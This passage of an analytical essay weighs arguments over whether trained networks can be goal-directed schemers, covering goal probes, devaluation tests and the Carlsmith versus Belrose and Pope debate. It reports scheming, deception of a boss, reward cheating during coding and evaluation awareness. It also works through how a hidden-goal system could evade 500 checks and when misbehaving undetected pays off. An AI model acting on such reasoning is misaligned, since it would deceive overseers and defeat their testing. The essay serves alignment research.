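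Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, sketch two ways of doing this with a machine: setting a reward to zero, or telling the agent that the reward has lost its value. Setting the reward to zero after training does nothing to a network like the maze solver, because it receives a picture of the maze and no information about rewards. It would keep heading for the cheese even if it were an excellent planner.

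Researchers could reproduce the effect of the rats' illness in such a network by training it a little more in a place with cheese but no maze, and penalising it for touching the cheese. They would then put it back in the mazes without further training. The control would be a copy of the network that had received the same penalties for touching some other object. Networks have an advantage over rats here because, as Schulz and Scheuber note, a copy differs from the original only in the history that the experimenter gives it. If the network pursued cheese less, the result would still be ambiguous, because the extra training might have weakened its response to anything yellow, even if it had stored no link between its moves and the cheese.

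An experimenter could give a language-model agent two tools that earn different kinds of points. In a separate part of the conversation, the agent would learn that one kind no longer counts. It would then be free to use either tool, but neither would return a result. Withholding results matters as much here as it did with the lever, because a language model can learn a pattern from what it has just read without any change to its parameters.

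How the agent learns about the change may matter too. Schulz and Scheuber distinguish learning from a description, such as a sentence that says the points are worthless, from learning from consequences, such as failed attempts to spend them. They illustrate the difference with an experiment in which some people received an electric shock after seeing a certain face, some watched another person receive it, and some were only told that the face predicted a shock. All three groups showed fear when they could see the face clearly. When the face appeared too briefly to notice consciously, those who had only been told about the shock no longer responded.

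Language models raise a further difficulty, because their training text describes how people usually behave. A model told that some points are worthless may stop collecting them because that is how such a story would continue. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or produce comparable states in them, and found that none had excluded this explanation. They suggest having other models predict the result. If the predictions are correct, the training text may be enough to explain the behavior. If other models repeatedly fail to predict a stable effect, researchers should look for its cause inside the model being tested.

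This objection is more serious for psychiatry, where researchers want to know whether a machine shares a process with people. A model that reliably stops pursuing worthless outcomes is sensitive to their value, whether it learned this from text or from experience. But if that sensitivity comes from familiar stories, it may disappear in situations that resemble none of them.

The grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues come close to a devaluation test, because removing the door makes the key useless. On the grid with two equally short paths, the model still picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Doing so took no extra steps, so it was not necessarily a mistake, but it suggests that the model tends to collect keys even when they serve no purpose. Unlike in the rat experiment, the model's input showed the change directly, and the model did not have to combine facts it had learned at different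 times.

### Can a classifier detect goal-directedness?

All these tests require an experimenter to design situations for a particular system. A tool that could detect goal-directedness from a network's internal state would be much more convenient. Xu and Rivera tried to build one. They reasoned that a system trained on *sparse* rewards, which come rarely, has to look further ahead than one trained on *dense* rewards, which come at almost every step.

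To imitate this with a language model, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. In the dense version, training corrected the model's prediction of every token in a text. In the sparse versions, it corrected only one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They then trained a classifier to identify how a model had been trained from its internal activations. On models trained with a different set of mathematics problems, the classifier ranked the one-token models as the most sparse, followed by the ten-token models and then the dense models, as expected. It also labelled a model trained on preferences between pairs of answers as sparse, with about 66% accuracy.

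This shows that a classifier can recognise traces of the training method, but not that it can recognise goals. Correcting one random token doesn't give a model a distant goal. Dense training can also produce a network that looks ahead, as it did with Leela's, which had a target for every position. A classifier that equates dense training with a lack of goals could miss such a network.

Xu and Rivera's checks in a simpler environment support the same conclusion. They trained classifiers on policies for a small game in which a taxi collects a passenger and delivers them to a destination. The classifiers could recognise how a policy had been trained. Xu and Rivera expected policies that used tree search to score higher than the policies they were built on, but the scores were about the same. They also sabotaged policies by changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and the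 classifiers rated these policies about the same as the originals. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers were responding to something else, such as how often a policy stays where it is, and they call this set of tests inconclusive.

### Probes that found nothing

Rajcic and Søgaard went further and argued that probes cannot find goals at all. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds' positions and spreads differed between the tasks. They then tested whether linear and non-linear classifiers could identify each network's task from its raw weights (its parameters). Neither kind of classifier did better than chance.

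They explain the failure by *multiple realizability*, which means that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so two systems that both pursue cheese may have no recognisable internal similarities. They accept that the type of classifier they used could also have caused the failure, but doubt it because both types failed.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than theirs. The small networks sort points and do not pursue goals, so the result is about recognising a task. The probe also had to work across separately trained networks. Ten interchangeable units in a layer can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes, and each order gives a different list of weights. A classifier trained on at most 1,000 examples could easily fail to learn that these lists are equivalent. Xu and Rivera avoided this problem because all their models started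 as copies of one network, so the same unit probably had a similar role in each.

Probes trained on a single network also avoid the problem of multiple realizability. The probes that read the Sokoban network's plans only had to work on that network, and the researchers confirmed the readings by editing the plans. So although multiple realizability is a strong reason to doubt that one detector could work for every network, it is a weak reason to doubt that researchers can find what a particular network pursues.

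Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a system's goal may depend partly on its surroundings, a point that would apply even within one network. A mouse might search for cheese while representing only "something yellow". A probe for cheese would then find nothing, although the mouse reliably finds cheese wherever cheese is the only yellow thing. They cite research in which the brain activity of mice tracked progress through a task without any explicit representation of the goal. A researcher who looks only for a stored goal could miss both kinds of pursuit. Testing the mouse with a yellow sponge would show more about its goal than a better probe for cheese would.

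### Reading a language model's plans

Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the internal activations of the model from their grid experiments, to recover the grid's layout, the positions of the model and the goal, and the model's next several moves. Non-linear probes could recover a rough map that included the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

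Such a map helps to explain mistakes, because a step that is wrong on the real grid may be sensible on the model's internal map. Researchers can then distinguish mistakes caused by an inaccurate map from mistakes in pursuing the goal.

The probes also showed that, before the model wrote out its reasoning, its activations contained more information about the whole grid and about moves several steps ahead. Afterwards, they contained less of this and more about the next move. A researcher who probed only at the moment of action would therefore find something closer to a simple reaction and miss the longer plan that was present a little earlier. Reading the activations can't show whether that plan caused the move. Testing this would require editing the plan before the model begins to reason and checking whether it moves to a different square.

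## Does the case against deceptive alignment need the dichotomy?

The sceptic's argument depends on the premise that nothing is both a bag of heuristics and an optimizer. The table shows whether this premise holds for each of nine systems, under both a wide sense of "optimizer" (an optimizing system) and a narrow one (a search-based optimizer).

| System | Bag of heuristics? | Optimizing system? | Search-based optimizer? |
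|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostat | yes, with two rules | yes, together with the room | no |
| Digger wasp | probably | yes, against small disturbances | unknown |
| Block's lookup table | yes, with one rule for each history | only if its stored actions all lead to one result | no |
| Llama3-8B doing addition | yes | no, it gives an answer and steers nothing | no |
| Chess network trained on Stockfish's judgements | probably in large part | yes, when it plays | unknown, though the program around it searches one move deep |
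| Leela's policy network | partly | yes, when it plays | partly: it looks ahead, but nobody has found a separate objective |
| Sokoban network | yes, in its parts | yes | yes, if marked targets and path values count as an explicit objective |
| Maze network | yes, with at least two drives | yes, but the target depends on the maze | unknown |
| Language-model agent on a long task | plausibly, within each forward pass | yes, in at least one long incident | yes, if its written comparison of plans decides what it does |

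The thermostat alone refutes the premise in the wide sense of "optimizer". In the narrow sense, the clearest counterexample is the Sokoban network, whose local rules together compare routes and reject bad ones. A sceptic can exclude it only by requiring a system to store its goal in one place. None of the nine systems is a search-based optimizer without heuristics, so if the two descriptions excluded each other, the narrow term would apply to none of them.

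Someone could still drop the premise and remain a sceptic. The best-known sceptical essay hardly uses it.

### A reply to the counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer" for an AI system that performs well in training in order to gain power later. He puts the chance that training produces one at about 25%, assuming developers use standard methods and the system is goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme. Part of his case is a counting argument. A system with almost any long-term goal may have a reason to do well in training, because it can pursue that goal afterwards. A system that does well without scheming needs a much more specific goal, such as doing what the training rewards. Many more goals therefore lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so, other things being equal, training seems likely to give a system a goal that leads to scheming.

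Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks only memorise. One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so astronomically many functions fit the 992 problems and disagree about the rest. A function picked at random from these would get a new sum right about once in 20,000 tries, yet trained networks generalise to new sums.

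Networks can represent the bad functions too. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 98.5% accuracy on the new data. Counting the functions that fit the training data is therefore a poor way to predict which of them training will find.

Both counting arguments treat every possibility as equally likely unless we know otherwise, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem with this principle. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and then a random chord (a straight line from one point on the circle to another), the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we pick the chord. The chance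 is 1/3 if we pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius for it to cross at a right angle, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. Similarly, the share of goals that lead to scheming depends on how we list the goals. The post still treats counting arguments as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

Carlsmith answered that rejecting the principle leaves open what to believe when we know very little. If all we know about a man is that he ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, it is reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food. Evidence about his tastes could easily outweigh this, and Carlsmith would welcome evidence that training disfavours schemers in particular. But networks' ability to generalize isn't obviously such evidence, because a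 schemer that solves new addition problems has generalized too.

Belrose and Pope weaken one argument for scheming, but they put the probability of scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less, and a figure that low seems to require evidence against it. They offer some, but only briefly. Deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which might struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually with the input, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices that nobody can stop it. Neither point assumes that a network must be either a bag of heuristics or an optimizer.

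### Goals as causes or as descriptions

Belrose and Pope appeal to heuristics in a backup argument, in case their first objection to the counting argument fails. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain others. If a system's goal explains its behaviour, we could then count goals even though we can't count behaviours, and the counting argument would survive. To answer this, Belrose and Pope attack *goal realism*, the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental. They prefer *goal reductionism*, on which talk of goals only classifies patterns of behaviour. In their view, a network learns "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", which people may or may not choose to summarise as a goal.

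Belrose later described this part as an argument "in the alternative", a legal term for a fallback. Someone who already rejects the principle of indifference doesn't need the argument.

Belrose and Pope give several reasons for reductionism. A system with a separate, replaceable goal would have to keep knowledge that is useless for its current goal, and specialising the whole network for its task usually works better. Goals in nature are also less precise than realism suggests. A frog snaps at flies, which in its surroundings are usually also small black dots, so it could evolve without a goal that distinguishes between the two.

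Belrose and Pope give the example of a hospital planner that uses a language model to generate $N$ plans for an operation, estimates with a classifier how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This planner searches for options that score high on an internal objective, so it fits the narrow definition of an optimizer. Belrose and Pope argue that it would still not try to prevent lawsuits in creative or dangerous ways. A harder search would just find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. If one plan in 10,000 fools the classifier, the planner has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan among 10 and an over 99.99% chance among 100,000.

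In this part of their case, they accept that a system can be an optimizer but deny that this makes it dangerous. However, the example depends on the classifier scoring plans by how closely they resemble past plans that led to lawsuits. One commenter sketched a system that instead scores plans by their predicted consequences, including how training will change the system's own goal. If that system searches hard enough and has almost any long-run goal, it has a reason to do well in training so that its goal survives. The commenter granted that the first extremely useful AI systems may have no such internal goal.

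Another commenter thought that the section's overall point was probably mostly true of language models and false of humans. Carlsmith replied similarly with an everyday example. He buys a flight to New York because he wants to go there, and he has in mind both the goal and how the flight serves it. A reductionist can explain this goal as something in his brain, but it is still part of the reason he buys the ticket. People also scheme when an overseer has selected them for good behaviour, so anyone who argues that AI systems won't must identify a relevant difference between them and people.

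In a footnote, Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal can't change without changing its behaviour in some possible scenario. Even if this is true, it doesn't rule out schemers. A schemer and an honest system could behave identically throughout training and differ only once nobody can correct them. Because they behave differently in that scenario, a reductionist can say that they have different goals.

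Belrose did not mean to deny that goals will describe some AI systems well. In the discussion of the essay, Belrose also suspected that internal search is almost always benign and that a system could ruthlessly pursue power without it. If so, a dangerous system might not be a search-based optimizer, and the sceptic's third premise is false in its narrow sense. Belrose's optimism is based on what training favours, so finding that many networks both search and use heuristics would not undermine it.

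### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith's report had already considered networks like the ones Belrose and Pope describe. In the section *"Clean" vs. "Messy" Goal-Directedness*, he calls a system's goal-directedness clean if we can separate its goal from a general-purpose engine that would pursue any other goal equally well. It is messy if it comes from a tangle of local heuristics, impulses and desires, in which nobody could clearly separate the goals from the beliefs or skills. He admits the distinction is not fully clear to him. Even the cleanest planner consists of small computations without goals of their own, so it is easy to confuse the levels of description.

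He thinks messiness is quite likely in advanced AI, and places people somewhere in the middle of the scale. Someone who didn't want a biscuit may grab one when they walk past the jar. A bond trader may do better by instinct than by explicit reasoning, though the same instincts would fail in another market. But people can also work out how to do a task they have never done before, and often do it decently on the first attempt.

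People are messy and still scheme, so messiness doesn't prevent scheming. Carlsmith sees messiness as closely akin to being "sphexish", or rigid like the digger wasp, and he treats sphexishness as a matter of degree. He assumes that the systems he discusses are flexible enough to pursue their goals competently in new conditions and to reason about what would help. A messy set of heuristics that met this standard could scheme without containing a clean goal.

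Messiness could make scheming harder, though. Carlsmith imagines two people applying for a job on a factory farm. One loves the work, and the other is an animal-rights advocate who wants to give the wages to animal charities. Even if they are equally intelligent and fit, the advocate will probably do the job worse, because compassion affects how a person handles an animal as well as what they want for it. A messy schemer could have the same problem with tasks it performs only to serve a later goal. But people can do such tasks well, as some spies do while working for governments they despise.

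Scheming may also require more flexibility than ordinary good behaviour. A helpful assistant can rely on many learned habits. A pure schemer is helpful because it has calculated that this will bring it power, and it must be ready to stop when the calculation changes, so its habits can't be completely fixed.

### What deceptive alignment requires

Carlsmith lists three requirements for scheming, close to those that Hubinger and colleagues gave for deceptive alignment:

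- The system has a goal that reaches beyond the period over which training pushes it to do well.
- It understands that it is in training and what the training rewards.
- It chooses to do well in training because it expects this to give it, or other AI systems, more power later.

None of these requires the system to keep its goal in a separate component. Carlsmith does assume that the systems he discusses make and carry out plans, but he asks separately whether training will produce such systems.

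The sceptical argument has at least four versions, which deny different requirements:

| Version | Its claim about trained networks | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict exclusion | They are bags of heuristics, so they can't be optimizers | The goal and the choice, if both need an optimizer |
| No separable goal | They have no goal that training could swap for another | A long-range goal that training could easily install, or that complying would protect |
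| Too little coherence | Their drives vary with context and over time | A goal that lasts, and a choice to comply that stays in force |
| Too brittle | Their rules fail outside familiar conditions | An understanding of training, and a choice based on it, that still work in new conditions |

### Strict exclusion

The Sokoban network and agents that really choose between written plans are counterexamples to strict exclusion. A sceptic could still claim that training rarely produces search inside a network, but an absence of search would not show that a network lacks a long-range goal. Vendrov, whose *Gradient Descent Doesn't Select for Inner Search* supports the sceptic's claim, warned that his argument applies only to inner search. Training might still favour systems that steer towards a goal by feedback, or that behave in a goal-directed way for other reasons.

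### No separable goal

The evidence for this version is better. Researchers have found no single component in the Sokoban or maze network that an engineer could replace to give the network whatever goal the engineer chose.

This makes one route to scheming less likely. On that route, a system already understands its training, and gradient descent gives it a long-range goal because a schemer would earn more reward. One small change might be enough if the system has a separate goal component, but in a tangle, many heuristics, tastes and habits of attention might have to change together. Suppose that 20 of them must change before the system benefits from scheming. Gradient descent favors small changes that improve the score, and the first of the 20 wouldn't improve it. If each change brings some benefit by itself, the difficulty disappears. Carlsmith takes the objection seriously but can't rule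 the route out, and he notes that people once found it incredible that eyes could evolve.

A messy schemer would also have less reason to comply with training, which schemers are usually thought to do to protect their goals. Training continues to adjust a system even when it is doing well, and if the system's goal is mixed up with its skills, these adjustments may change the goal anyway.

A system could also develop a long-range goal before it knows anything about training, perhaps because developers reward it for long projects, and scheme for that goal later. The goal could depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations*, report that Claude 3 Opus has schemed for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others, though it rarely schemes in general. These results would also fit a model that always cares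 about both, but they illustrate how a system could scheme without having the same goal in every context.

### Too little coherence

Mallen and Shlegeris analyse which motivations training selects. A motivation gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. In their simplest model, three kinds of system could do about equally well:

- one that wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it
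- one that schemes for a long-range goal
- a "kludge" with many narrower motivations, such as making tests pass when it writes code and pleasing the user when it chats.

A network in a new environment may have no narrow motivation that fits. If it can still work out what will earn reward, training will strengthen whichever broader motivation led it to do so, which favours coherence. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, and then a few narrow motivations would be enough.

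Current systems give the sceptic some support. *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* (2026) notes that these systems tend to break down in very long contexts, where their errors often accumulate. Redwood Research's *Risk from Fitness-Seeking AIs* (2026) describes current systems' misalignment as "still somewhat incoherent", but adds that it increasingly resembles a drive to do well in training and evaluations. Its author considers systems with that drive safer in many ways than classic schemers. The July 2026 incident, in which hundreds of agents kept up a joint attack for days, suggests that incoherence is unreliable protection even against goals limited to a test score.

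A deceptive system also doesn't need to be perfectly coherent, because incoherence exposes it only if its lapses look bad. Suppose a model with a hidden goal lapses 1% of the time, and testers check it 500 times. If it openly pursues the hidden goal whenever it lapses, its probability of passing every check is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. If it instead stops pursuing the hidden goal and is simply helpful when it lapses, it always passes.

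The forgetful model would be a borderline schemer, since habit would explain some of its good behaviour. Training might also remove its hidden goal. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that if a schemer never has to do anything in training except earn reward, its other tendencies may weaken from lack of use, leaving a system whose only goal is reward. This would make lasting deception less likely, but whether it happens depends on how training changes unused parts of a network, and we can't infer that just from the presence of heuristics.

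### Too brittle

The reward for scheming comes after training, often in conditions the system has never encountered. Carlsmith gives the example of AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft. It adapts to many situations within the game, but it would need to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a plan to gain power. *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* similarly argues that a kludge tuned to its training tasks is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies competently. A schemer must also distinguish a real opportunity from a trap set by testers, and a mistake could expose it.

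Brittleness comes in degrees. The Sokoban network, for example, handled more boxes and larger boards than it was trained on, but only up to a point. Developers have strong reasons to extend such limits because they want systems that can handle new tasks. Carlsmith regards this as one of the best reasons to expect flexible reasoning in advanced AI. The argument from brittleness could therefore be sound for one generation of systems but not the next.

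Belrose and Pope's point about gradual change would strengthen this version if networks could not learn to switch behaviour sharply. But Mallen and Shlegeris cite a model, studied at Anthropic, that tries to cheat its reward when it writes code and behaves well when it chats. The difference between coding and chatting is obvious, though, and a schemer might have to respond to much subtler signs that nobody is watching.

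### Harm without search

A brittle system can also cause harm by being competent in the wrong way. Barnett (2020), in *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search*, describes an agent that controls a lunar lander. During training, the landing pad is always red. The agent learns three rules:

- If red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%.
- If red ground is to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right at 45%.
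- If red ground is directly below, run both at 35%.

In deployment, the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red. The lander steers competently into the crater, although it never compares possible actions. More knowledge of the world would not correct this error, because the lander has located the red ground accurately.

Barnett argued that this structure could scale up. A more capable agent could recognise thousands of situations and call a complicated subroutine in each, such as one that finds the fastest route to Paris. A commenter objected that finding a route involves search. Barnett replied that the search would work properly, and that the fault would lie in the outer rules that decide when to use it.

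Hubinger disagreed, describing such an agent as an optimizer whose objective changes with the situation. He doubted that a system could become capable enough to pose a serious risk without optimization, though he was very uncertain. Barnett compared the agent to a person who must become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. We could invent a single objective for this person, but it would explain no more than the instructions do. The choice of description matters in practice because a tool that looks for one objective inside the network could miss the rule that sends the lander into the crater.

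*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) agrees with Barnett on the definition. It defines the pursuit of an unintended goal in new conditions without making Hubinger and colleagues' structural assumptions, so a system can meet the definition with or without internal search.

The lander is not deceptive. It doesn't know that anyone is training it, and it would fly to a red crater during training too if there were one. A sceptic about deceptive alignment can therefore accept all of Barnett's argument. But the argument does show that we can't infer that a network is safe just because it only follows heuristics. Testers could catch the lander's fault by painting a crater red, whereas a schemer would try to recognise such tests and pass them.

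### What tests for deception measure

An experiment can show a language model deceiving people without showing that training gave it a deceptive goal of its own. In one by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 plays an investment manager, receives an insider tip, trades on it and hides this from its boss, although the prompt never tells it to lie. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that GPT-4 produced a coherent sequence of deceptive actions, but points out that the prompt supplied both its role and its objective. Once the model has hidden the trade, its own words also become part of the text it continues and influence what it writes next.

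The model may not even take the situation seriously. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) asked several models how plausible they found the prompts in MASK, a prompt collection for testing deception. Larger and newer models generally found most of the settings unconvincing, and every model except Gemma rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than a comparison set. A model that thinks it is playing a character may not intend to deceive anyone. A tool that looks for deceptive intent inside the model would then find none, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the tool had failed.

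Test results also depend on whether models recognise the tests. Mallen and Shlegeris warn that developers who keep correcting a model after bad evaluations might teach it to spot evaluations, and they think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), by someone who builds such tests full time, argues that frontier models are less aware of evaluations than people suppose, and that observers mistake other behaviour for consistent awareness. If that is right, current models may not meet the second requirement for scheming, an understanding of their own training, although recognising a test is only part of that understanding.

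Haroen, Lorkowski and Nellessen (2026), in *Propensities Please*, test the choice to comply more directly. They train a model on invented documents until it believes that no effective oversight exists, then look for misaligned behaviour that it had previously held back. The test resembles the experiments with spoiled food, because it changes a belief that should matter only to a system that behaves well because it is overseen. It doesn't require reading the model's reasoning or editing its internal states. But it can't distinguish a model that calculates whether to comply from one that follows a single rule, "behave well if someone is watching", because both would change their behaviour in the same way.

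A graded version of the test might separate the two. Suppose that a system gains $g$ by misbehaving undetected, loses $\ell$ if its overseers catch it, and believes that they will do so with probability $q$. A system that weighs these should misbehave when

$$(1-q)\,g > q\,\ell.$$

The gain has to exceed the loss at $q = 0.5$, but only a ninth of the loss at $q = 0.1$. Researchers could vary both the stakes and the chance of detection and see whether the model's behaviour changes at the predicted points. If the model followed the simple rule about being watched, its behaviour would not depend on the stakes. A larger set of rules could still match the calculation over the range they test.
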